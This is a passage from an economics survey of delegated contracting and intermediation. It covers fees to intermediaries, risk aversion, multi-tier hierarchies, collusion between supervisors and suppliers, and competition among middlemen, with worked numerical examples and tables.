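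The order of contracting matters because a fee works only if the intermediary pays it before learning what the supplier will accept. In the earlier example, the intermediary pays 0.25 for a promise of 1. If it can approach the supplier before signing, it will sign and pay the fee only once the supplier has agreed to a price. The contract is then worth 0.75 to the intermediary on delivery and nothing otherwise, so it offers the supplier 0.375. The principal keeps 0.25 in 37.5% of cases, or 0.094 on average. The principal would earn more, 0.125 on average, by charging no fee and promising 0.5.

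Limited liability also rules out the contractor's half-share contract. A contractor with a cost above 0.5 depends entirely on the subcontractor, and if the subcontractor refuses, the contractor loses the 0.125 it has paid.

### An intermediary that dislikes risk

An intermediary who can afford the fee may still dislike the risk. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (1998) study a supervisor who can learn about an agent's productivity in *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs*. The principal would let a risk-neutral supervisor keep whatever profit the hierarchy made, but has to balance incentives against insurance when the supervisor is risk-averse.

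Faure-Grimaud and Martimort (2001), in *On some agency costs of intermediated contracting*, apply a similar idea to an intermediary that does none of the work and whose subcontract the principal does not control. Gick (2004) restates their model in *Optimal Auditing Under Intermediated Contracting*. The supplier's cost is low, middling or high, and the principal never wants to use a high-cost supplier. The intermediary's job is to screen those suppliers out. The budget includes a rent for the low-cost supplier, which could otherwise claim that its cost was middling. The intermediary can try to keep that rent by offering terms that only a low-cost supplier would accept. If the supplier has a middling cost and refuses, the intermediary reports that its cost was high.

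The principal must pay the intermediary enough to make this gamble unattractive. Suppose low and middling costs are equally likely and the rent at stake is 1. An intermediary that is indifferent to risk needs a sure payment of 1, because the gamble would give it a 50% chance of 2. A more cautious intermediary that values a 50% chance of 1 at 0.38 needs only 0.49, and one that values that chance at 0.14 needs only about 0.14.

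In this model, the intermediary earns less rent the more risk-averse it is. This seems to conflict with Mookherjee's summary, in which the principal has to pay the intermediary a premium for bearing risk. But the intermediary in Gick's version can always walk away with nothing when the supplier is hopeless, so it never has to risk its own money. Its rent comes from that protection against loss, and risk aversion only makes it less willing to gamble.

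Both effects appear if the intermediary in the fee example dislikes risk but has plenty of money. Suppose its attitude to risk does not depend on its wealth. If it would give up 0.03 to avoid a fair coin toss for 0.25, the principal's best fee and price bring an expected profit of 0.231. If it would give up 0.16, the expected profit is 0.216, which is close to the minimum. Profit rises again for still more cautious intermediaries, because an extremely cautious one values a large margin little more than a small one and so passes nearly the whole price on to the supplier to make a deal more likely. In this example, dislike of risk costs the principal at most about a seventh of its profit, while a complete lack of money costs it half.

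### Any number of tiers

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (2001), in *Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies*, proved that intermediaries need not cost the principal anything in hierarchies with any number of tiers and branches. They keep the conditions of the 1995 result and add a technological one, that a manager must be able to summarize the costs of everyone below in a single number.

The scheme starts with contracts, which pass down the hierarchy one tier at a time. Each manager accepts a contract and chooses a profit target before offering contracts to the tier below, so managers must commit before they can learn their subordinates' costs.

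Each level then reports its costs to the level above. Suppose the principal wants bookcases and two departments can make them. In one department, the manager's own plant builds the frames for 10 each, and two workshops offer to make the shelves for 12 and 15 per bookcase. (All these figures include rents.) The manager reports a cost of 22, the frame plus the cheaper set of shelves. The other department reports 25.

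Finally, production targets pass down the hierarchy. The principal compares 22 with what bookcases are worth to it and orders 100, all from the cheaper department. That department's manager orders 100 sets of shelves from the cheaper workshop. The principal does not need to know which workshop that was, or how the 22 divides between frames and shelves.

Each manager's pay rises linearly with the department's profit, which is the value of its output minus what it pays the tier below. Mookherjee explains that this value is what the manager one tier up would be willing to pay for the output. Mookherjee and Reichelstein show that under this scheme a manager's best strategy does not depend on what the other branches do, even though each branch's orders depend on the others' cost reports.

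The scheme extends to more tiers because each contract gives a manager the same incentive to economize as the party above. Each manager therefore makes the tier below the offers the principal would have made, so the argument for one intermediary applies again at each tier. Calvo and Wellisz used the same kind of repetition to add layers of supervisors.

In the fee example, the scheme passes the promise of 1 down the chain and the fee of 0.25 up it. Every intermediary except the last pays 0.25 to the party above and collects 0.25 from the party below, so it ends with zero whatever the supplier does, and only the last one bears the risk. With three intermediaries, the fees raise the supplier's offer from 0.0625 to 0.5 and the principal's expected payoff from 0.031 to 0.25.

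The last intermediary, which deals with the supplier, therefore has to have the money. If it has none, it will take its usual margin, and the principal's profit will drop to 0.125 however rich the other intermediaries are.

The condition on technology is also demanding. A single number can sum up a department's costs only if the department's cost per unit does not change with the size of the order and the work divides neatly into stages. The hierarchy also has to match the way the work is divided. Mookherjee notes that a firm with a single product can group its plants by the input they make, but a firm with several products needs a division for each product. Grouping by input would require coordinating inputs that go into different goods, and one cost figure per division is not enough for that.

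### Limiting what the intermediary may offer

A principal that cannot charge a suitable fee may still be able to restrict the terms an intermediary offers. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) work out how much this can achieve. In their model, the principal never communicates with the agent, the party below the intermediary. The principal publishes a list of permitted menus, where each item on a menu is a complete deal, such as a price and a quantity. The intermediary, which has private information, picks a menu from the list, and the agent picks an item or walks away.

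Their Theorem 1 shows that menus can achieve a rule linking outcomes to the two parties' information if and only if the rule meets two conditions. The intermediary must want to participate and report honestly given what it expects of the agent, just as it would if the principal heard from both parties directly. The agent faces a stricter condition, because it must want to participate and report honestly whatever the intermediary knows.

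The agent's test for accepting a deal is stricter under delegation because the intermediary's choice of menu can reveal what the intermediary knows. A principal who hears from both parties can keep each one's report from the other, and may get the agent to accept a deal that is good for the agent only on average. An agent who has seen the menu can infer when the deal is a bad one and refuse it. The loss from delegation is therefore what the principal could have gained by keeping the reports secret.

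In some settings that secrecy is worth nothing. Thereze and Vaidya consider a seller that reaches a consumer through an intermediary, which can also keep the product for itself. Suppose the intermediary and the consumer each have a private valuation drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If the seller only sets a wholesale price, its best choice is 0.444. Intermediaries with valuations below a third don't buy, the rest charge consumers a monopoly price, and the seller expects to earn 0.296.

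The seller does better by tying the wholesale price to the resale price and promising to buy back unsold stock for 0.5. An intermediary that values the product at 0.8 then pays 0.605 for it and must offer it to the consumer at 0.8. Without that requirement, it would ask for 0.9. An intermediary that values the product below 0.5 buys it at 0.5, offers it at 0.5 and returns it if the consumer refuses. The seller now expects 0.417, as much as from the best possible auction between the intermediary and the consumer. The intermediary needs cash or credit to buy the product, but it never makes a loss.

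In other settings, no list of menus is good enough. Suppose two partners own a business jointly, and the partner who values it more should get all of it. A mediator who hears from both can arrange this without outside money if their shares are similar enough. Thereze and Vaidya prove that this is impossible when one partner makes offers to the other under rules set by the principal, for any shares and any distribution of valuations.

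A partner who makes the offers and places a low value on the business will almost certainly sell, and the efficient rules pay that partner too little for the share. Suppose the partners have equal shares and valuations spread evenly from 0 to 1. A proposer who values the business at 0.5 already owns a half worth 0.25, but would expect only 0.125 under the efficient rules. The principal could cover some of the gap by charging the other partner, but would still have to add about 0.04 on average from outside.

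These results assume that the principal can enforce its restrictions. If it can, a restriction solves the pure intermediary's problem, because a principal that can insist on an offer of 0.5 to the supplier needs no fee.

### Managers, large contractors and small ones

Managers seldom meet the conditions on money and risk. On a project worth 10 million with costs spread as in the example, a manager would have to put 2.5 million at stake. A narrower range of costs does not reduce this much. If the work costs between 4 and 6 million, the stake is still 2 million. The firm can recover part of the stake by lowering the manager's salary, but only up to the full salary. Mookherjee therefore doubts that the result describes managers, who are likely to dislike risk and have limited wealth.

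A firm has an advantage over its managers because it can often see what they spend and set rules for them. Thereze and Vaidya study a purchasing division that knows the value of what it buys but spends the firm's money too freely. In their model, the firm and the division cannot pay each other. Under a standard condition on the distribution of those values, the firm should let the division negotiate as it likes up to a cap on expected spending. If high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones, a published maximum price for each quantity can work equally well in their model. These rules limit overspending but do not eliminate it, because the division still buys too much when its spending is below the cap.

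Large contractors are better candidates because they can pay a fee and survive a failed job. Mookherjee gives defence procurement and health-care contracting as the most likely cases, with a government as principal and large corporations below it. Even there, a contractor preparing a bid has good reason to collect its subcontractors' prices before contracting with the principal, and Mookherjee notes that the principal may find this hard to prevent. The subsidy for subcontracting also tempts a contractor to exaggerate what its subcontractors cost.

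A small contractor usually has neither the money nor the appetite for risk that a large deposit requires. If it can put up only 1% of the value of the work, the principal's profit in the fee example rises from 0.125 to 0.135. Controlling the price that reaches the supplier could raise it to the full 0.25. Where intermediaries are poor, better accounts are therefore worth far more to the principal than small deposits.

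In *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, a review of this literature, Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025) call the finding that hierarchies can be efficient "quite fragile". They conclude that a growing firm must either invest in very good internal controls or accept growing inefficiencies once it passes some size. The fee example suggests that the finding is more sensitive to some of its conditions than to others. With a shortfall of money, the principal loses only part of the benefit, and loses little if the shortfall is small. But if the intermediary can talk to the supplier before signing, a contract that relies on the fee leaves the principal worse off than charging no fee at all.

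## Why principals delegate anyway, and what collusion changes

None of the intermediaries discussed so far leaves the principal better off than dealing directly with the agents would. The revelation principle implies that a principal who hears from the same people can always do as well without an intermediary, provided that communication, calculation and contracts cost nothing, the principal keeps its promises, and agents do not collude. The principal's loss from cutting out a tier depends on which of these assumptions fails.

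### Knowledge that does not fit in a report

Nobody at the top of a large organization can process everything the people below them know. Mookherjee calls sharing this work perhaps the most important benefit of delegation, but found in 2006 that no theory had combined the cost of processing information with incentives.

Economists have made more progress with limits on communication. In 1992, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein studied suppliers that can choose from only a few possible messages, although their costs can take any value in a range. Their 1997 paper, *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, instead limits the number of "if … then" clauses in a contract, since somebody has to write, read and enforce each one.

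For example, suppose a principal must have a job done, and a contractor and a subcontractor could each do it at a private cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If communication were unlimited, the principal would hold an auction, hire the cheaper firm and pay 0.667 on average.

Now suppose the contractor cannot report its cost at all. A principal that makes the decisions itself does best to offer the subcontractor 0.5. If the subcontractor refuses, the principal pays the contractor 1, the most the job could cost it. The average payment is 0.75.

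The principal could instead promise the contractor 0.94 for the finished job, deduct 0.5 if the contractor does the work itself, and let it deal with the subcontractor. A contractor with a cost of 0.2 then offers the subcontractor 0.35, and one with a cost of 0.8 offers 0.65. These offers are closer than a flat 0.5 to the 0.2 and 0.8 that the principal would prefer, and the average payment falls to 0.688.

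Melumad and colleagues describe this as a flexibility gain that outweighs a control loss. The contractor acts on its exact cost, which the principal never learns, but it also biases the decision in its own favour. A deduction of 0.5 corrects this bias exactly only for a contractor whose cost is 0.5. If the contractor can choose among several contracts with different deductions, its choice roughly reveals its cost and the correction improves. The table shows the principal's average payment.

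| Reports the contractor can choose from | Principal decides who works | Contractor decides, and the principal sees who did the work | Contractor decides, and the principal sees only the finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.672 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| Unlimited | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.750 |

Melumad and colleagues prove that delegation does at least as well as central control, however many clauses the contract may have. Their proof needs the same conditions as costless delegation, most importantly that the principal can see production or payments. It also needs a restriction on the form of the suppliers' costs.

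If the principal sees only that the job is finished, it cannot deduct anything when the contractor does the work itself. The contractor goes back to offering half its own cost, and the principal pays 0.75 however many reports it allows. The contractor still uses its local knowledge but keeps the whole benefit. The principal does better by deciding for itself after hearing a report of either "low" or "high".

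### A principal that cannot keep its promises

Delegation can also keep a principal from changing a contract that it would later want to revise. In an earlier example, the principal cut the order meant for a supplier with a unit cost of 3 from 10 units to 9, which reduced the rent of a supplier with a unit cost of 2. But once a supplier has reported a cost of 3, the principal would like to restore the tenth unit, and the supplier would agree. A supplier with a cost of 2 that expects this can demand a rent of 10 again.

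The principal can avoid the problem by publishing a payment for each quantity and letting the supplier choose how much to make. By the time the principal can infer the cost, the supplier has already made the 9 units. They can then renegotiate only the payment, and neither side can gain from changing it without the other losing. Mookherjee credits this argument to Paul Beaudry and Michel Poitevin, who published it in 1995.

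The argument supports leaving a decision to the supplier, but not using an intermediary. Governments do use a third party for a similar reason. They leave interest rates to an independent central bank because they would otherwise be tempted to create inflation. But as Mookherjee points out, a principal that breaks its other promises may also take back the authority it has delegated.

### Bundling two suppliers

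Some intermediaries know more about suppliers than the principal does. Suppose an intermediary knows two suppliers' exact costs and so pays them no more than that. The principal then faces a single supplier whose cost is the total cost of the work. Whether this helps the principal depends on whether the job needs both suppliers or either one could do it.

The next table gives the principal's expected profit when the job is worth 1 and each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the last column, the intermediary knows no more than the principal and has no money to pay in advance.

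| | Principal deals with both suppliers | Intermediary knows both costs | Intermediary knows neither cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job needs both suppliers | 0.042 | 0.074 | 0.019 |
| Either supplier could do the job | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.220 |

When the job needs both suppliers, each has a reason to overstate its cost to get a higher payment. Overstating also makes the job less likely to go ahead, and if it doesn't, the other supplier loses its rent. Separate suppliers ignore the other's loss, just as Cournot's copper and zinc monopolists ignored the harm each did to the other's sales. An intermediary that collects the profit on both inputs bears the whole loss, so it exaggerates less. In the example, the virtual cost of the job falls from twice the true cost to one and a half times, and the job goes ahead in 22% of cases instead of 12.5%.

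When either of two separate suppliers could do the job, the fear of losing it to the other discourages each from overstating its cost. An intermediary that profits from both loses nothing when work moves from one to the other, so it lacks this restraint and the principal pays more.

The result for substitutes holds when the two inputs are perfect or nearly perfect replacements. The result for complements is less robust, because a party with private information about both inputs can coordinate its lies about them. Mookherjee notes that the proof relies on particular cost distributions, and that bundling can hurt the principal even with complements if the two suppliers are unlike each other.

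In the example, the gain from delegating comes entirely from what the intermediary knows. If the intermediary knows neither supplier's cost, it has to leave rents to both and also takes a rent of its own. The principal's profit on the job that needs both suppliers then falls to less than half of what it would be if the principal dealt with them directly.

### Why not just ask the intermediary?

A principal could keep the decisions and pay the knowledgeable intermediary a flat fee for its advice. If the advice were honest, the principal could pay each supplier exactly its cost. Before the fee, it would expect 0.167 from the job that needs both suppliers, more than twice what it gets by putting the intermediary in charge. But the suppliers would pay the intermediary to exaggerate their costs, and a flat fee gives it no reason to refuse.

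Jean Tirole analysed this kind of bribery in 1986. In his model, as Mookherjee describes it, a supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of how productive a worker is. The supervisor can hide this evidence but not forge it.

The same logic applies to the supplier with a unit cost of 2 or 3. If the order meant for the high-cost supplier is 10 units, proof that the cost is 2 saves the principal a rent of 10. The supplier would pay the supervisor up to 10 to hide that proof. The principal can match the bribe by offering the supervisor 10 for the proof. It can also reduce the order meant for the high-cost supplier, which lowers the rent and therefore the largest bribe the supplier would pay.

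If the proof turns up in a quarter of all cases, the rewards average 2.5. A supervisor that is indifferent to risk will accept a salary that is 2.5 lower, so the threat of collusion costs the principal nothing. A supervisor that dislikes risk wants extra pay for an unpredictable income, so the principal does best to combine smaller rewards for the supervisor with weaker incentives for the worker. Even a supervisor that refuses all risk can be worth hiring if its salary is low enough, because it will still hand over evidence that productivity is low, which helps the worker.

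### Two answers about supervisors who only have hints

Supervisors often have an impression of a supplier's cost that they cannot prove. In *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) study a supplier whose cost is either low or high and a supervisor who receives one of two signals about it. Each signal makes one cost more likely but does not rule out the other. The supervisor can offer the supplier a secret deal on what each tells the principal and how they split the proceeds.

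They find that the principal loses nothing by delegating in this setting. Contracting only with the supervisor, who then contracts with the supplier, gives the principal as high a payoff as the best collusion-proof contract that includes both.

The principal gains nothing from contracting directly with the supplier. A direct contract would weaken the supervisor by giving the supplier something to fall back on if it refused the secret deal, but it would also make collusion more efficient. The supervisor does not know the supplier's exact cost, so it distorts the secret deal to reduce the supplier's rent, much as a principal shrinks orders. These distortions make collusion less effective, and the supervisor would have less reason to impose them if the supplier had a better fallback.

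In this model, the principal does best with a supervisor whose information is good but imperfect. A signal that reveals nothing is useless, and so is a perfect one, because the supervisor and supplier then collude as if they were one party that knows the cost.

Gorkem Celik reached the opposite conclusion about delegation by changing what the supervisor knows. Celik's model has at least three possible costs, and the supervisor can rule some of them out but cannot tell the rest apart. For example, with three possible costs, the supervisor might learn only that the cost is not the highest. Delegation then generally leaves the principal worse off.

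A supervisor in charge of the supplier orders too little, to keep the supplier's rent down. In Celik's model, the principal can reduce this distortion by offering the supplier a direct contract that is worth more to efficient suppliers. An efficient supplier then has less to gain from pretending to be inefficient, so the supervisor has less reason to cut the order. The same remedy fails with the noisy signals in the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, and Mookherjee finds it hard to give a simple reason why.

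Alberto Motta argued in 2009 that both analyses leave out a useful kind of contract, an amnesty that lets a supplier avoid supervision by declaring its own cost to the principal. Motta shows that if the parties must accept or refuse the principal's contract before they can collude, central control with an amnesty overcomes collusion completely under either kind of information, while delegation does not. Mookherjee wrote in the same year that nobody had studied the more realistic case in which the parties can also collude over whether to accept the contract.

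Mookherjee and Masatoshi Tsumagari showed in 2004 that when an intermediary knows the suppliers' costs exactly, putting it in charge leaves the principal no worse off than keeping it as an adviser who can collude with the suppliers. The colluding parties have no secrets from one another, so contracting directly with the suppliers gives the principal no extra control over them. The adviser's theoretical advantage of 0.167 over 0.074 therefore disappears. Mookherjee and Tsumagari also found that the results on bundling still hold when suppliers collude, and that delegating to one of the suppliers is always worse than dealing with both. This helps explain why firms employ managers who coordinate complementary work without doing any of it.

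### An intermediary that can see the work

Collusion matters for hidden effort as well as hidden costs. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, consider an architect who draws a blueprint and a builder who works from it. The builder can tell from the blueprint whether the architect worked hard, but nobody can observe the builder. Neither the architect nor the builder has any money.

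Suppose the project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the architect and the builder both work hard, 0.5 if only the builder does, 0.4 if only the architect does and 0.2 if neither does. Hard work costs the architect 0.08 and the builder 0.2. If the principal pays each separately for success, the architect needs a bonus of 0.267 and the builder needs 0.5, so the principal expects to pay 0.613 in total.

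The principal could pay less if the builder reported on the architect, but a builder whose pay does not depend on its report has no reason to refuse a bribe from an architect who has shirked. The principal can avoid asking for a report by promising the builder 0.6 for success and letting it hire the architect. If the blueprint is good and the project succeeds, the builder will pay the architect 0.1 and keep 0.5, which is just enough to make its own hard work worthwhile. The principal now expects to pay 0.48.

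Baliga and Sjöström find that the right choice of contractor depends on the work. The builder should be in charge when the architect's job takes little effort, but may skimp on the architect when it takes a lot. The architect may then be the better choice if a good blueprint makes the builder's effort more productive. Such a blueprint also lowers the bonus the builder needs, so the architect profits from working hard. For some projects, the principal does best by paying both and letting them make side deals with each other.

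### Inflated subcontracts

Collusion also undermines the contracts that remove a contractor's rent. When the principal pays part of the subcontract price, the contractor and subcontractor have a joint reason to overstate it.

Under the half-share contract described earlier, the contractor keeps half of 1 minus the subcontract price. Suppose the two firms agree on a price of 0.4 but report 0.6, and the subcontractor secretly returns most of the extra 0.2 to the contractor. The contractor's share of the profit falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so any kickback between 0.1 and 0.2 leaves both firms better off. Together they gain 0.1, which comes from the principal. If nothing limits the price they can report, they gain the most by reporting 1, and the principal keeps only the 0.125 that the contractor paid at signing.

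Taxing the contractor's own work creates a similar problem. Mookherjee also notes that the contractor could do the job itself, pay the subcontractor a little to claim the work as its own, and avoid the tax. The principal therefore needs records that the two firms cannot falsify together. Without them, it may have to reduce the subsidy and accept too little subcontracting.

### Which benefits justify an extra tier

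A benefit counts in favour of a tier only if the principal could not get it more cheaply while still paying the suppliers itself. This condition matters most for local knowledge. Melumad and colleagues compare a principal that decides everything after a single round of reports with a contractor that controls both the decisions and the money, but real organizations can separate control of decisions from control of money.

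Mookherjee describes later work with Tsumagari (2008) that allows several rounds of messages. The principal can contract with everyone while the workers talk to each other and decide what to produce. Large Japanese firms have often worked this way, with headquarters employing everyone and teams solving problems on the shop floor. If the principal can check the workers' messages to each other, this arrangement does at least as well as putting one worker in charge of another's contract. The gain in flexibility is then a reason to let workers make production decisions, but not to add a tier that takes a margin. If the principal cannot easily check the messages, delegating the contracting too can be better.

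Car manufacturers in Spain kept some control over dealers that set their own prices and advertising. Mookherjee cites a study of their contracts by Benito Arruñada, Luis Garicano and Luis Vázquez, in which most manufacturers could audit a dealer's accounts and all could end the contract if the dealer breached certain duties. Mookherjee adds that better information technology has no clear effect on delegation, because easier communication helps manufacturers or other principals decide centrally, but easier monitoring makes delegation safer.

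A principal has a stronger reason to add a tier when the intermediary knows about complementary suppliers, because the principal cannot simply buy honest advice from someone the suppliers can bribe. The same applies to a contractor that can see whether others did their work. In the example with two necessary suppliers, the informed intermediary raises the principal's expected profit by 0.032, net of the intermediary's rent of 0.049.

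Bundling competing suppliers gives the principal no such gain. Collusion alone does not justify adding a tier either, because it only reduces what the principal could have achieved by dealing directly. An intermediary that offers only a single point of contact is worthwhile only if it saves the principal more in negotiation and paperwork than it takes in rent.

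## What competition does to the rents

In the one-supplier chain, each intermediary could pass on only half of what it received because nobody else at its tier could offer more. Competition among the intermediaries or among the suppliers at the bottom can reduce this margin.

### Rivals that can reach the same supplier

In the example with v = 1 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the principal promises 0.5 to whichever of two intermediaries delivers the work, and both can approach the same supplier. If one offers the supplier 0.25, the other can offer 0.26 and take the job. They outbid each other until the offer reaches 0.5 and neither has any margin. The principal then expects 0.25, as much as it would get by dealing directly, even if the intermediaries have no money.

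The same thing happens at every tier with such rivals. If only one intermediary in a chain of ten lacks a rival, the principal loses no more than it would if that intermediary were the only one in the chain.

However, the rivals must compete over what they pay the supplier. Suppose the principal instead gives the contract to whichever intermediary asks for the lowest payment on delivery. An intermediary with nothing at stake can profit from any positive price by offering the supplier even less. If the winning bid is 0.2, the intermediary offers the supplier 0.1 and the principal's expected payoff is 0.08, less than the 0.125 it would get from a single intermediary without bidding. Intermediaries with money can bid for the upfront fee instead, so the principal doesn't need to work out what the position is worth.

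*Searching and Bargaining with Middlemen* (2013) studies small producers and consumers who must find a middleman before they can trade. The parties negotiate prices, and no middleman can dictate terms. The middlemen's fee per transaction becomes negligible as the traders become more patient.

Margins shrink more slowly if intermediaries compete on volume. Suppose the principal wants a large pool of suppliers to do many small jobs, and each intermediary decides how many suppliers to sign up, taking its rivals' numbers as given. An intermediary that signs up fewer suppliers lowers the price that suppliers receive, but its rivals share the saving. With n intermediaries at a tier, the rent that the tier adds to the required price is 1/n of what a lone intermediary would add.

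| Rivals at each tier | Share of principal's profit left after each tier | Principal's profit with three tiers of intermediaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.188 |

These figures may be optimistic, because the intermediaries in the example can influence only the price they pay. Bizzarri (2025), in *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks*, finds that supply chains lose more when firms can influence both the prices they pay and the prices they charge.

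### Why the margin returns

Rival intermediaries often differ in skill. If one can organize the job for 0.05 less than the other, it can win by offering the supplier only 0.45 and keep the remaining 0.05.

Now suppose two competing intermediaries each have their own supplier, and each supplier's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal holds an auction in which the lower bidder wins and receives the other's bid, up to a ceiling of 0.5. Each intermediary bids its supplier's virtual cost, which is twice the true cost. Intermediaries in *Multistage Intermediation in Display Advertising* follow the same rule when they bid for their customers.

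If the suppliers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2, the intermediaries bid 0.2 and 0.4. The principal pays 0.4, which the winning intermediary splits equally with its supplier. In an auction between the suppliers themselves, the principal would have paid 0.2.

| Who stands between the principal and the two suppliers | Chance the work gets done | Principal expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.75 | 0.417 |
| Two intermediaries that can both reach both suppliers | 0.75 | 0.417 |
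| Two intermediaries with one supplier each | 0.44 | 0.229 |
| One intermediary that can reach both suppliers | 0.41 | 0.220 |

When both intermediaries can reach both suppliers, they compete to carry the suppliers' bids and their commission falls to zero. When each can reach only its own supplier, the principal does barely better than with one intermediary in charge of both suppliers, because each supplier still has only one route to the principal and the intermediary on that route can charge for it.

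Competition may be weak even when people can choose their intermediary. *Competing intermediaries in online display advertising* (Stavrogiannis, Gerding and Polukarov, 2012) studies buyers who choose between two intermediaries, each running an auction with a minimum price. *Single-Item Auctions with a Monopolist Intermediary* (Liu, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of this line of work. Every buyer goes to the cheaper auction if the two minimum prices are far apart, but buyers may split between the auctions if the prices are close, so an intermediary can charge slightly more than its rival without losing all its customers.

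### An intermediary with many suppliers

In *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*, Tian Bai and colleagues study a single intermediary that can choose among several suppliers. Their model is based on online work platforms such as Upwork and Freelancer, which disclose little about how they select workers. The principal promises the intermediary a share of whatever the work earns. The intermediary then runs an auction among suppliers, each of which knows only its own cost. The principal sees how the work turned out but not how the auction went, and it cannot charge the intermediary a fee.

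In the worked example, a task earns 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each of two suppliers would succeed half the time, so the work is worth 2 on average. Their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A principal that deals with them directly gives the job to the cheaper one and pays it the other supplier's cost. This payment averages 2/3, which leaves the principal 4/3 on average.

Now suppose the principal promises the intermediary a share α of the earnings. The intermediary expects to receive 2α, and a supplier's virtual cost is 2c, so it hires a supplier only if that supplier's cost is at most α. The chance that at least one supplier qualifies is 1 − (1 − α)², and the principal expects

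2(1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)²).

An equal split would give the principal 0.75. It does best by promising about 42% of the earnings, which gives it 0.77. The work then gets done two times in three.

The price of double marginalization is the ratio of the principal's profit without an intermediary to its profit with one. Here it is √3, or about 1.73, so the intermediary costs the principal 42% of its profit. The principal loses 0.56, but the intermediary earns only 0.31, partly because worthwhile work doesn't get done a third of the time.

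The same calculation for other numbers of suppliers shows how competition at the bottom helps.

| Suppliers | Share promised to the intermediary | Principal expects, dealing directly | Principal expects, through the intermediary | Intermediary expects | Price of double marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 1.333 | 0.770 | 0.307 | 1.73 |
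| 5 | 0.30 | 1.667 | 1.165 | 0.308 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.818 | 1.431 | 0.258 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1.980 | 1.891 | 0.071 | 1.05 |

With one supplier, the intermediary's price ceiling determines both what it pays and whether the work gets done. With many suppliers, their bids usually determine the price, and at least one is almost certain to have a cost below the ceiling, so the ceiling rarely blocks a job. The principal can therefore promise the intermediary a smaller share with little risk of the work going undone. The intermediary gains from the suppliers' rivalry at first, but it loses once the principal can get the work done for a very small share.

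The principal benefits only indirectly. Liu and colleagues explain why with a model, motivated partly by AI agents' online purchases, in which a seller can reach bidders only through an intermediary. The intermediary decides which bids the seller sees and runs its own auction among the bidders. The winner then submits whatever bids secure the item at the lowest price under the seller's rules. As a result, any auction the seller designs works like a fixed price, however many bidders there are.

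Bai and colleagues model only one intermediary, but they justify letting the principal set the contract by citing competition between platforms. When Amazon raised its commission on Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, to 20% in 2015, many clients moved to alternatives such as Prolific. If workers can also use several platforms, this competition should reduce the platforms' margins, and the model would overstate the principal's loss.

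### How large the loss can be

Bai and colleagues also look for the largest possible loss when all suppliers are equally likely to succeed and draw their costs independently from the same distribution. This maximum depends on how unusual the best suppliers can be.

The monotone hazard rate condition is a common assumption. It holds if, as the price on offer drops in equal steps, the fraction of still-willing suppliers who drop out at each step never decreases. It rules out distributions in which a few suppliers are far better than the rest. An even spread of costs satisfies it, and so do the cost spreads cᵃ from the one-supplier chain.

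Under this condition, the worst-case ratio over all distributions and numbers of suppliers lies between e (about 2.72) and 3.033. The principal therefore always keeps at least about a third of what it would earn by dealing directly. With one supplier, the worst case is exactly e, which matches the maximum loss of 63% per tier found earlier for the spreads cᵃ. (The published theorem gives e² for one supplier, but its proof gives e.)

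For any fixed distribution that meets the condition, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of suppliers grows, but the guaranteed improvement is slow. If every supplier is worth hiring, the formula guarantees a ratio of at most 2.2 with 100 suppliers and 1.3 with a million. In the example with evenly spread costs, the ratio is much lower, at 1.05 with 100 suppliers. Suppliers that cost more than the work is worth add nothing, and in the worst case that Bai and colleagues construct, even a large pool rarely contains a supplier worth hiring.

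A weaker condition, called regularity, requires only that the virtual cost rise with the true cost. Under this condition, the loss has no fixed limit. If the value of the work minus the supplier's cost is κ times as large for the best supplier as for the worst, the worst-case ratio grows in proportion to the logarithm of κ.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows how this happens. A seller reaches one buyer through an intermediary. The buyer's valuation ranges from 1 to a little above 27, and within that range the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x^1.5. Without the intermediary, the seller would charge 1 and always sell. With the intermediary, the seller still charges 1, but the intermediary adds 2 in the hope that the buyer's valuation is high. The item then sells 19% of the time, so the seller's expected revenue drops from 1 to 0.19, while the intermediary expects 0.38.

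Distributions with still more extreme valuations can push the seller's share arbitrarily close to zero, but in this family of distributions even a 7% share requires the highest valuation to be more than 285 billion times the lowest. Losses of several times the principal's remaining profit are therefore plausible where a few suppliers are exceptionally good, but a nearly total loss from a single intermediary is implausible.

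### When many suppliers are not enough

Bai and colleagues leave chains of several intermediaries to future work. Extending their example to two intermediaries suggests that competition among suppliers limits the principal's loss from the second much less than the loss from the first. With 100 suppliers, adding one intermediary reduces the principal's expected profit from 1.98 to 1.89, and adding a second reduces it to 1.60.

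The difference comes from how each intermediary saves money. The lower intermediary runs the auction, and lowering its price ceiling saves it money only when the ceiling determines the price, which is rare with 100 bidders. The upper intermediary pays the lower one a fixed amount per completed job, so any cut saves it money on every job, and it keeps cutting until the risk of losing the work becomes substantial. Protecting the principal in a longer chain therefore requires competition in the upper tiers too.

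The model also assumes that suppliers do not collude. If the two suppliers in the worked example share what they know and bid as one, the principal's expected profit through the intermediary falls from 0.77 to about 0.70. An intermediary can do little against such a group except name a price. Bai and colleagues study an intermediary that can only name a price, and under the monotone hazard rate condition they find a worst-case ratio of at most 3.448, not much above 3.033. Intermediaries may also organize the collusion. *Maximizing revenue in the presence of intermediaries* (Aggarwal, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2021) notes that buyers may collude through the intermediary that represents them, and that the seller usually doesn't know which buyers each intermediary represents.

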